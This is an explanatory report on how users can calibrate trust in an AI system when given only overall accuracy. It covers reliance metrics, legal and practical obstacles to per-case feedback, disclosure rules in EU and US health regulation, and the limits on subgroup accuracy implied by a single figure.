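# Aggregate-only performance information and trust calibration: what users can judge about an AI system from its overall accuracy

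## What users are told about an AI system's accuracy, and what calibrated trust means

Aggregate performance information summarises how often an AI system was right over many cases. The most familiar example is overall accuracy, the share of all outputs that were correct. Many users have little else to help them decide how far to trust a system. Researchers who study how people work with computers use the term trust calibration for how well that trust matches what the system can do.

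Suppose a clinic buys a triage tool that sorts arriving patients into those who must see a doctor at once and those who can wait. The vendor reports that the tool was right in 80% of its test cases. If the clinic's patients resemble those in the test, about one in five of the tool's outputs is wrong, but the nurses who use it every day never learn which ones.

### How much a user might know

The clinic could be worse off. With no performance information at all, the nurses would have only their own impression of the tool's outputs.

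The source of an overall accuracy figure matters. Stated accuracy is the accuracy users are told the system reached on earlier test data. Observed accuracy is the system's accuracy on the cases users have worked through themselves, and a manager could report it as a bare total (17 of the last 20, say) without revealing which three were wrong. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes the two because the test data may be very different from the cases a system handles in use. The paper points out that a user in the clinic's position has only the stated figure, a few observations of her own and whatever she knows about the field.

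Disaggregated results report performance separately for groups of people or types of case. The tool might be right for 90% of adults and 40% of children. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, created a similar situation in the laboratory. They trained a program to read the distorted characters in CAPTCHA images, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots, and deliberately left two of their four image collections out of the training. They then mixed the images so that the program was right half the time overall. A worker who knows which style of image the program reads well can use that to decide which images to hand over to it, but the overall figure of 50% doesn't help with that choice.

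A confidence score comes with each output and is the system's own estimate of how likely that output is to be correct. Per-case feedback comes later, once somebody has compared the output with the ground truth, which for the clinic might be the doctor's eventual diagnosis. The two serve different purposes. Nurses can consider the confidence score while the patient is still in the waiting room, though it may be wrong. Feedback is too late to help that patient, but nurses can use it to learn where the tool tends to fail and whether its confidence scores are worth using.

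### Trust and reliance

People use "trust" to mean both an attitude and an act. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose terms much of the later work has adopted, separates the two. It defines trust as an attitude, namely a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, which for a system like the triage tool means acting on the output.

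Lee and See connect trust and reliance with a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere with the last step. A nurse may trust the tool but ignore it because she has no time to open it, or because using it takes more effort than it saves. She may also doubt it but follow it anyway at the end of a long shift. Reliance is therefore imperfect evidence of trust, and an experiment that records only what people did cannot fully show what they thought.

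Over-reliance means acting on a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Older research on automation calls much the same failures "misuse" and "disuse". Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They illustrate disuse with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

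### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. Suppose a triage tool is right four times in five. A nurse who expects that accuracy is well calibrated. One who expects the tool to be right 99 times in 100 overtrusts it, and one who expects it to be right only half the time distrusts it.

*CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for monitoring trust while people use a system, writes this as a signed gap:

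Δ = H − M

H is an estimate of the person's trust, and M is an estimate of the system's trustworthiness at the same moment. The person counts as calibrated while the gap between them stays within a tolerance τ, which designers should set lower for riskier work. If H is 0.95, M is 0.80 and τ is 0.10, the gap of 0.15 counts as over-trust. The formula is only as informative as M, and if the clinic knows only the system's overall accuracy, M is 0.80 for every patient.

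Resolution describes how closely a user's trust follows changes in the system's reliability. If the tool that is right for 90% of adults and 40% of children is used on 80 adults and 20 children, it gets 72 adults and 8 children right, so its overall accuracy is 80%. A nurse whose trust is 81% for adults and 76% for children has an average trust of exactly 80% across these patients, so her overall calibration is perfect. But her resolution is poor, because her trust is only 5 percentage points lower for children than for adults, while the tool's accuracy is 50 points lower.

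Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to particular parts of a system or particular times. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function or mode of a system on its own merits. The nurse might rely on the tool's sorting of patients but disregard its estimates of waiting times. With high temporal specificity, trust also follows changes over time, so she becomes warier after a software update or in a flu season unlike any in the test data. An accuracy figure that the vendor computed once for the whole system supports neither kind of specificity. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, saw signs in their data that people carry an impression of a model's performance from one kind of task to another where it may not hold.

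When people express their trust as a probability, calibration and resolution become separate terms in one equation. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the output was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. A standard decomposition splits it up:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is zero when stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Resolution measures how far the actual frequencies behind a person's different judgements lie from the overall frequency. Uncertainty depends only on that overall frequency, so the person can't change it. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses this decomposition to score people's judgements on calibration and resolution separately. A nurse who puts the chance that the tool is right at 80% for every patient has a calibration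 error of 0 and a resolution of 0, so her score equals the uncertainty, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A colleague who answers 90% for adults and 40% for children also has a calibration error of 0, but her resolution is 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.8)² = 0.04, which lowers her score to 0.12. The vendor's single figure is enough for the first nurse's judgements but not for her colleague's, which require knowing how the tool's accuracy differs between adults and children.

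### Right on average, wrong in the case

For each patient, a nurse has to follow the tool or overrule it. Suppose she follows it for 80 patients out of 100 because it is 80% accurate, but her choice of when to follow it has no connection with when it is right. On average, she will follow 64 correct outputs and 16 wrong ones, and overrule 16 correct outputs and 4 wrong ones. Her rate of reliance matches the tool's accuracy, but she makes 32 mistakes about when to rely on it. A nurse who could tell the correct outputs from the wrong ones would also follow the tool 80 times, but would make none of these mistakes.

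Models also have difficulty telling their correct answers from their incorrect ones, which makes their confidence scores less informative than they look. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that, on some of its datasets, a model can be well calibrated on average while assigning the same confidence to its correct and incorrect predictions. Researchers who study models tend to call the ability to separate the two "discrimination", which corresponds closely to resolution in people.

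*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) quantifies the effect of this gap for large language models. It uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one (1.0 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). In one simulation, a model has a 25% error rate and a well-calibrated confidence score with an AUROC of 0.71, which the paper describes as typical of published results. Reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers requires discarding 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss is still about 28%. These results are simulated, but the same arithmetic would apply to a triage tool with the same numbers. A nurse who acted only on its most confident outputs would avoid most errors but lose much of the tool's benefit.

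### Measuring reliance

Many studies simply ask people how much they trust a system. That yields one global attitude, whereas calibration, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues, requires researchers to link people's judgements to evidence about performance in concrete cases. Experiments therefore tend to add measures of behaviour. In the usual set-up a participant makes a decision alone, sees the system's output, and then confirms or revises the decision. Yin and colleagues computed two fractions from such records:

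- Agreement fraction: the number of cases in which the final decision matches the system's output, divided by all cases.
- Switch fraction: the number of cases in which the participant first disagreed with the system and then changed to its answer, divided by all cases in which the participant first disagreed.

They presented both fractions as measures of trust. Two years later, Lu and Yin used the same fractions as measures of reliance. That term fits Lee and See's vocabulary better, since both fractions record what people do.

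A hypothetical example with two nurses shows how the fractions work. Both nurses see the same 20 patients, and the tool is right about 16 of them. They at first agree with the tool on the same 12 patients, and it is right about 11 of these. They disagree with it on the other 8, where it is right about 5 and wrong about 3. Each nurse then switches to the tool's answer for 4 of those 8 patients. Nurse A switches only where the tool is right, while Nurse B switches in all 3 cases where it is wrong and in 1 where it is right.

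| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 16/20 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Switch fraction | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Over-reliance | 0/3 | 3/3 |
| Under-reliance | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Correct decisions before seeing the output | 14/20 | 14/20 |
| Correct final decisions | 18/20 | 12/20 |

The switch fraction is the more informative of the two, because 12 of each nurse's 16 agreements would have occurred without the tool. Neither fraction shows whether the tool helped or harmed a nurse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of how studies measure reliance, found eight studies that used each fraction and objects that both ignore whether the advice was correct. The over- and under-reliance rows follow the definitions in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which considers only cases where the user and the system initially disagree. Among those cases, over-reliance is the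 share of the system's wrong outputs to which the user switches, and under-reliance is the share of its right outputs to which the user does not switch.

Researchers have to report both how often users accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones, since a user can improve the first rate by accepting every answer and the second by rejecting every answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw a model's reasoning trace accepted 75% of its correct answers. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 100%, so the study also reports how often users accepted wrong answers.

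Anyone with a log of decisions can compute the agreement and switch fractions. The measures in the rows below them in the table also require the ground truth for each patient, which an experimenter has but the clinic in the example does not. The clinic's managers could therefore calculate how often their nurses defer to the tool but could not tell Nurse A from Nurse B.

### Where the question comes from

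Lu and Yin asked how people decide how much to rely on a model when information about its performance is absent or scarce. In one of their three experiments, participants learned the model's overall accuracy on a first batch of tasks but nothing about its accuracy on any single task. In explaining a result, Lu and Yin note that these participants could not work out their own performance precisely. They defend the setup as realistic in one sentence of a footnote, saying that in real life only aggregate information may be available for "various reasons like privacy concerns".

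The footnote cites no law, study or deployed system, and none of the experiments tests its claim. Lu and Yin took their tasks from a study of real speed-dating events with known outcomes, so they had the right answer for every case and deliberately withheld it. This doesn't weaken the experiments, because a participant who sees only a total is in the same position whatever the reason.

But the reason users lack feedback matters when applying the results, because different obstacles call for different remedies. Elsewhere in the paper, Lu and Yin mention other obstacles, such as outcomes that take years to appear. If privacy rules really do leave the clinic with only the tool's overall accuracy of 80%, the practical problem is how to help nurses make better use of that figure. If the clinic could lawfully check the tool's outputs against its own patients' later diagnoses, it could give the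 nurses the missing feedback.

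## Why deployers may be able to release only an overall figure

Per-case feedback can reveal a person's outcome. Suppose the triage tool marked a patient as able to wait, and a colleague later tells a nurse that this output was incorrect. The nurse now knows that the patient needed a doctor at once. In any yes/no task, someone who knows the prediction and whether it was correct can work out the true answer, so feedback on correctness is as sensitive as the outcome itself.

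An organisation that uses an AI system (a "deployer" in EU law) may therefore have good reason to publish an overall figure and withhold the verdicts on individual cases. But privacy is only one of several obstacles to per-case feedback, and it affects fewer users than one might expect.

### What one verdict reveals

The disclosure is usually smaller when a task has more than two possible answers. If the tool sorted patients into five levels of urgency, "correct" would still reveal a patient's level, but "incorrect" would rule out only one of the five. A nurse with experience of the tool could often narrow this down. If she knows that it rarely misses by more than one level, "incorrect" for a patient it placed at the top level almost certainly means that the patient belongs at the second.

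For a verdict on a prediction to harm someone, the user must also be able to identify that person. In the speed-dating tasks that Lu and Yin used, marking each prediction right or wrong would have revealed whether a real person wanted to see his or her date again. But participants saw only a profile of 22 features, such as age, race and how attractive the person found the date, so the harm would depend on whether a stranger could recognise the person from it.

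A doctor can be told whether the tool was right about a patient she is treating without a breach of privacy, because she is already allowed to read the patient's record, including the diagnosis. Privacy mainly keeps her from learning from other people's cases, such as those at a different hospital or from the vendor's other customers. This is a loss because her own patients may include very few of the cases in which the tool tends to fail.

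### Health-data and data-protection law

The Privacy Rule of the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs how hospitals, insurers and most other health organisations handle patients' records. It allows them to use a record without the patient's written authorisation for treatment and for "health care operations", which include quality assessment and the evaluation of outcomes. A US clinic can therefore compare the triage tool's outputs with its own patients' diagnoses and give the results to the staff who need them for that work. It generally can't send those results, with patients' names, to an unconnected clinic considering buying the tool, unless the patients authorise it.

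The first clinic could remove the names. HIPAA does not restrict properly de-identified data, and one accepted method is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, small geographic areas and most dates more precise than a year. However, the second clinic would learn nothing beyond the total from a bare list of verdicts. To learn where the tool fails, its staff need to know what the cases were like, and those details make patients easier to recognise. A former patient of the University of Chicago's medical centre raised this concern in *Dinerstein v. Google*, objecting that the centre had shared records with Google for research on predictive models without removing dates and free-text notes. A federal appeals court ended the case in 2023 because the patient had not shown an injury that entitled him to sue, so it did not decide whether the sharing was lawful.

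The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person who could be identified, directly or indirectly. It prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as the provision of health care or the patient's explicit consent. An organisation that replaces names with codes but keeps the key must still comply. Properly anonymous statistics fall outside the regulation, so an overall accuracy figure is much easier to release than a list of cases.

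A British case from 2017, under the law that preceded the GDPR, shows that testing a system on patient records can be unlawful even when clinicians are allowed to use the system in care. The Royal Free hospital trust in London had given DeepMind, Google's AI company, the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that alerts clinicians to acute kidney injury. The UK's data-protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law, partly because it had not properly told patients about this use of their records. The regulator objected to the use of so many records for testing, and the remedy was for the trust to establish a proper legal basis. It did not stop clinicians from using the app for their own patients.

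HIPAA and the GDPR restrict who may see case-level results and for what purpose, but they don't limit every user to an overall figure. Both can allow a clinic to check a tool against its own patients.

### Small numbers in published tables

Users would learn more from disaggregated results than from a total, and the results need not name anyone, but publishing them can break rules about small counts. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main US public health-insurance programmes, forbids those who publish from its patient data to show any count from 1 to 10, or any percentage from which a reader could work out such a count.

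Suppose the clinic had to follow this rule when publishing the triage tool's results for 80 adults and 20 children, with the earlier accuracy rates of 90% and 40%.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Children | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| All patients | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The rule directly removes both counts of 8. The clinic also can't publish the 72, the 12 or the two percentages, because a reader could use them with the totals to work out the missing counts. Only the bottom row and the size of each group remain, so readers learn that the tool was right for 80 out of 100 patients, but not how much worse it does with children.

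The clinic could publish the whole table once it had data on about 140 patients, because at the same rates the smallest counts would then reach 11. It would need many more patients to report separate results for infants and teenagers, or for night and day shifts. The CMS rule covers what people publish from the agency's data, so it would not stop the clinic from giving the full table to its own nurses.

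A minimum count also doesn't always protect patients' privacy. If the tool had been wrong about all 20 children, the count of 20 would pass the threshold, but anyone who knew the tool's outputs could work out every child's outcome. Even an overall total can reveal individual outcomes if the clinic updates it after each patient. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a statistic reveals about any one record, can reduce this risk.

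### Outcomes that the deployer does not have

Sometimes a deployer can't release results for individual cases because it doesn't know which predictions were right. A hospital may send a patient home because a tool rated her as low-risk, and never learn that another hospital admitted her a week later. If she dies at home, the death certificate goes to a state office. The United States combines these records in a National Death Index, but the index is available only for health and medical research, so a hospital can't use it for routine checks on its software.

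A body that has records of both the original case and its later outcome can link the two. CMS pays for the care of many older patients wherever they receive it, so when it measures how often a hospital's patients are readmitted within 30 days, it can count readmissions to any hospital. It sends each hospital a confidential report with the individual discharges behind its result. This shows that outcomes can be lawfully linked across institutions and returned case by case on a national scale. The reports are less useful as feedback on a particular prediction, because the measure covers two years and much of the information is old by the time it arrives.

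Delay can be a problem even when one institution holds all the data. Lu and Yin give college admission, long-term investment and matchmaking as examples of decisions whose results take a long time to appear. Results are also slow in criminal justice. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges over the following two years. A judge who saw one of those scores would have had to wait just as long for that feedback. The vendor may also update the tool during such a wait, in which case the results describe a version no longer in use.

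Other outcomes never appear because the decision itself prevents them. Lu and Yin point out that a college that rejects a student will never see how that student would have done there. These missing outcomes affect the overall figure as well as the individual verdicts. Suppose a lender's model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 540 of those 600 repay their loans. The model was correct for 90% of the people it approved. If none of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, it was correct for 940 applicants in all, but if all of them would have repaid, it was correct for only 540. The lender's records are therefore consistent with any overall accuracy from 54% to 94%.

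Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) call this "the selective labels problem." One of their main examples is bail, where a court can observe whether defendants return for trial only if a judge releases them. Some judges release more people than others, so their method uses the lenient judges' cases as some indication of what would have happened to defendants whom stricter judges kept in jail. It yields estimates of performance over many cases but can't supply the missing outcome for any one defendant. In these settings even the overall figure is partly an estimate, and a deployer that presents it as a count overstates what it knows.

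The triage tool has a milder version of the same problem. When it sends a patient to a doctor at once, the doctor may prevent the emergency that would have shown the referral was right.

### Chat logs, sealed tests and trade secrets

Conversations with chatbots often contain health problems, family disputes and confidential work, so companies are reluctant to let anyone read them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, used automated classifiers to sort users' messages so that nobody on the research team saw their content, and it reported only totals. Privacy clearly shaped the results that outsiders received, but it can't explain why a person lacks feedback on her own conversations, which she has already read. She lacks it because nobody has checked the chatbot's answers. The study did classify some exchanges by whether the user's next message suggested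 satisfaction, but a user can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

Asking users for consent can avoid the privacy problem. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free access to a chatbot in return for permission to publish their conversations, and released a million conversations as *WildChat*. Researchers can grade the answers in such a collection one by one. However, the people who agree may not be typical of all users, and they are probably less likely to discuss the most sensitive matters.

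With a sealed test set, withholding individual results protects the test itself. GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues published in 2018, lets developers download the test questions but not the answers. They upload their model's predictions to a server, which returns a score for each task. If the server also marked each prediction right or wrong, one submission would reveal the entire answer key for any task with two possible answers. Developers could then train models on the key, and later scores would mean little. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from seeing which kinds of question a model gets wrong or spotting errors in the answer key. The organisers choose to accept these limits, though they could publish the answers to each set of questions once they had replaced it with a new one.

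Companies also withhold information to protect their business. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant in Wisconsin argued that the use of COMPAS in his sentencing was unfair because the vendor treated its formula as a trade secret. The state's supreme court let judges keep using the scores but required a written warning with them. Among other things, the warning had to cover the formula's secrecy and the lack of a completed study validating the tool on Wisconsin's population.

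Yet the secrecy in *Loomis* covered how COMPAS calculated its scores, and an outsider can check how often the scores were right without knowing the formula. ProPublica's reporters did this by obtaining the scores through a public-records request and comparing them with Florida's open court records. Trade secrecy blocks this kind of check only if it also covers the outputs or the test results, which depends largely on what the vendor claims as secret and what the customer accepts in the contract.

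### Forced and chosen limits

Deployers can do more about some of these obstacles than others. Some are legal bars, some are facts about the data, and others are choices, even if people make them for good reasons.

| Obstacle | Kind of limit | What could lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Health-data and data-protection law | Legal bar for some recipients and purposes | A treatment role, consent, effective anonymisation |
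| Small-count rules | Legal or contractual bar on some published tables | More cases or broader groups |
| Outcome held elsewhere | Fact about the data, often with a legal bar on sharing as well | A body that may lawfully link the records |
| Late outcome | Fact about the data | Time |
| Outcome never seen | Fact about the data, created by the decision | Overriding the system in a random sample of cases |
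| Private chat logs | Partly law, partly company policy, and often no ground truth | Consent, followed by grading of the answers |
| Sealed test set | Choice | Publishing old questions after replacing them |
| Trade secrecy | Choice that the law protects | A contract term, a court order or a disclosure rule |

To collect the random sample in the fifth row, a lender would have to approve some applicants who its model predicts will default. Few hospitals would agree to delay treatment for patients whom a triage tool had marked as urgent. For some decisions, therefore, the limit is about as hard to get around as a legal one.

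Lu and Yin also list a more ordinary obstacle, that a model's designers may simply not tell users how well it performs. The clinic may be in a similar position. It holds its patients' diagnoses and may normally use them to review quality, so the main obstacle to giving its nurses regular feedback is probably the work of matching outputs to outcomes. A clinic that says it can offer only an overall figure "for privacy reasons" should be able to name the rule that prevents it from showing staff the results for patients they have treated.

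### What the EU AI Act requires

Disclosure rules can force a vendor to release outcome data, but only if someone recorded it. The EU AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for emergency patient triage. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it.

Under *Article 13* and *Article 15*, as reproduced on the European Commission's pages, a provider must state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. *Article 13* specifies that the level given must be one that the provider has tested and that deployers can expect. This guarantees the clinic some statement of accuracy, but neither article prescribes a metric. A provider could presumably report the share of urgent patients that the tool catches alongside, or instead of, the share of all outputs that are correct.

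The duty to report results for groups is weaker. Article 13 requires a provider to describe performance for specific persons or groups only "when appropriate". It also requires the provider to disclose any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy, without that qualification. If the vendor knows that its triage tool does much worse with children, a child's arrival would probably count as such a circumstance. However, the provider might satisfy this duty with a warning that "accuracy may be lower for children", which gives a nurse much less to go on than a figure such as "40%".

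Neither article requires accuracy figures from the deployer's own site or per-case feedback. Article 13 does, where relevant, require the provider to explain how a deployer can collect, store and interpret the system's logs. These give the clinic a record of the tool's output for each patient. To measure accuracy locally, the clinic has to compare that record with patient outcomes from its own files.

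These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the act, came into force on 27 July 2026, only days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III will take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI that is part of a product under EU safety legislation, such as many medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. A triage tool might fall into either group. The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the compliance problems behind the change partly to late technical standards.

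The Omnibus also addresses a conflict between privacy law and group figures. Checking whether a tool is less accurate for one ethnic group requires data on patients' ethnicity, which is among the "special categories" of data that the GDPR protects most strictly. The original act gave providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends that basis to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. An EU hospital may therefore be freer to check for ethnic bias than before. Age is not a special category, so comparing adults with children does not raise this difficulty, although the diagnoses needed for the comparison are still health data.

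### The US rule on source attributes, and its repeal

The United States went further on paper, for a narrower set of tools, and has since reversed course. In January 2024 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health-record software, published a rule known as HTI-1. It required developers whose certified software included "predictive decision support interventions" to give users a set of facts about them called source attributes. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes these interventions as technology that derives relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that officials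 came to call the source attribute rules the "AI model card" requirements, and that they applied only to tools supplied as part of certified health IT. A hospital that bought a separate triage app from another company would not necessarily have received this information.

The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health-technology association, lists some of the attributes, including the tool's output, its intended use, out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers had until the end of 2024 to comply. Users had to be able to find the information in plain language, either on the screen or through a link.

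The rule's list of attributes, at § 170.315(b)(11)(iv) of the certification regulations, also covers performance, with measures of validity and fairness in three settings: test data from the same source as the training data, data from a different source, and local data. Validity means roughly how well the tool's outputs match the truth, and fairness measures normally compare results across groups of patients. HTI-1 thus included overall, group and local figures, whereas the EU articles leave out local ones. But it allowed developers to mark the external and local results as unavailable, so a developer could comply with a figure from its own test data and no results from the hospital. HTI-1 did not require per-case feedback.

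ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged doctors and nurses to tell their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" But in December 2025, ONC proposed to abolish the requirement to provide these attributes, as part of a wider deregulation known as HTI-5. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The proposal as a whole drew more than 6,400 public comments. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association, whose members use these tools, wanted ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged.

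ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. It dropped many of its other proposals, removing 14 certification criteria instead of the planned 34, but kept this one. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that the revised criterion contains no source-attribute requirements, and that developers will no longer have to meet the accompanying risk-management requirements for predictive tools. The old duties formally remain in force until the change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

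According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), part of ONC's reasoning was that developers had reported little engagement from most clinical users. That is plausible, since a nurse in a busy emergency department is unlikely to click through to a description of test data. But low engagement from clinical users is weaker evidence about the people who choose and monitor a hospital's software, who might consult the information once a year and still use it well. The reports also came from the companies that bore the cost of compliance.

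Developers can still publish the same information as before the repeal. National Law Review advises developers of predictive tools to check their remaining obligations under customer contracts, anti-discrimination law and, where they apply, the requirements of the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. Legal 500 expects many capabilities the rule removes from certification to depend on contracts and market expectations. A US hospital that wants to know how accurate a tool is for children, or for its own patients, will increasingly have to ask for those figures before it signs a contract.

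## What a user can and cannot work out from one accuracy figure

A hospital that doesn't get those figures has to decide how to use the tool from its overall accuracy alone. How much worse that makes the decision depends on how unevenly the tool performs. Suppose a triage tool is right for 95% of patients with injuries, who make up 70% of arrivals, and for 45% of patients with illnesses, the other 30%. Its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 80%. A nurse working alone is right 75% of the time with either kind of patient.

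### Following the tool with and without the split

If the nurse knows only that the tool is right for 80% of patients and she is right for 75%, her best fixed rule is to follow the tool every time. If she followed it for a random 80% of patients and relied on her own judgment for the rest, she would be right for 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 75% = 79%.

If she also knows the split, she can follow the tool for injuries and use her own judgement for illnesses. She is then right for 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 75% = 89% of patients. The 9-point gain comes entirely from knowing where the tool is weak.

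Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) name these two results in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. The "rational baseline" is the better of always following the AI and always following the human, here 80%. The "rational benchmark" is the accuracy of an ideal decision-maker who sees each case and both recommendations, and knows how all three relate to the truth. If the kind of complaint is the only useful information about a patient, the benchmark is 89%. The 9-point difference between them is the unit for measuring a real person's losses.

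Their "reliance level" is the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI, so in a yes/no task it equals the switch fraction. They divide a person's shortfall from the benchmark into reliance loss and discrimination loss. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and it would remain even if the person chose the best cases in which to follow the AI at that rate. Discrimination loss comes from choosing the wrong cases.

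Suppose the nurse and the tool make their errors independently within each group. They then disagree on 35 patients in every 100, roughly 19 with injuries and 16 with illnesses. The ideal decision-maker follows the tool only for the 19 with injuries.

| Policy when nurse and tool disagree | Reliance level | Final accuracy | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow for injuries only | 55% | 89% | 0 | 0 |
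| Always follow | 100% | 80% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Follow 55% of the time, at random | 55% | 78% | 0 | 1.25 |
| Never follow | 0% | 75% | 1.56 | 0 |

A nurse who follows the tool's advice at the right overall rate, but chooses at random when to follow it, does worse than one who always follows it. A manager who coaches staff towards that rate without telling them where the tool fails could therefore make their decisions worse.

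The framework classes the nurse who always follows the AI as over-reliant, which is a little unfair because it compares her with someone who knows how often she and the AI are each right for each kind of patient. She knows only the overall accuracy, and always following the AI is the best fixed rule she could choose from that. The framework does not distinguish her loss, which comes from missing information, from one caused by poor judgement.

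Guo and colleagues used it to reanalyse three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help further because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little and most of the shortfall was discrimination loss.

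In another study, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better at this that even the ideal decision-maker gained little by also consulting their answers. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss and a similar reliance loss compared with those who saw a heat map of the words behind its prediction. An accuracy figure is the same for every review, so it can help someone distinguish between cases only if she combines it with something that varies, such as how sure she is of her own answer.

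Suppose the nurse is sure about half of her patients and right for 95% of them, and unsure about the rest and right for 55%, which averages to 75%. She could keep her own answer when she is sure and take the tool's when she isn't. If the tool is 80% accurate for the patients she is unsure about, she will be right for 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5% of all her patients. But the tool's 80% figure is an average over all patients, and the tool may be less accurate for the ones she is unsure about.

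### How far accuracy can fall within a group

The total does set limits on how much worse. Write *a* for overall accuracy, *p* for the group's share of all cases, *x* for accuracy in the group and *y* for accuracy everywhere else. Then

a = p·x + (1 − p)·y, so x = (a − (1 − p)·y) / p

Accuracy in the group is lowest when the tool gets everyone else right (y = 1) and highest when it gets everyone else wrong (y = 0). Since no accuracy can be below 0 or above 1,

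max(0, (a − 1 + p)/p) ≤ x ≤ min(1, a/p)

Duncan and Davis published bounds of this kind in 1953. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, state them for elections, where analysts know each precinct's vote totals and racial makeup but not how each racial group voted. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, explain that the bounds are "sharp", meaning that every value inside them is consistent with the totals, so narrowing them requires more information or an added assumption.

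For a tool with an overall accuracy of 80%, they work out as follows.

| Group's share of cases | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 30% | 33% | 100% |
| 50% | 60% | 100% |
| 70% | 71% | 100% |
| 90% | 78% | 89% |

At 80% accuracy overall, the tool could be wrong every time for any group of up to 20% of patients, because all its errors might fall in that group. For the 30% of patients with illnesses, the nurse can conclude only that its accuracy is between 33% and 100%. She can be certain that the tool is more accurate than her own 75% in a group only if the group contains more than 80% of all patients. At 99% accuracy overall, the tool could be wrong every time only for groups of up to 1% of patients, but that is still up to 500 people a year in a department that sees 50,000.

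Real gaps are usually smaller than the worst case. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) named poor performance in unlabelled subsets "hidden stratification", and found differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. These subsets tended to be rare, badly labelled or hard to recognise, or to be ones where the model had learned a misleading cue. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) reports some differences above 20%. A fall of 20 points would lower the triage tool's accuracy from 80% to 60%, well below the nurse's.

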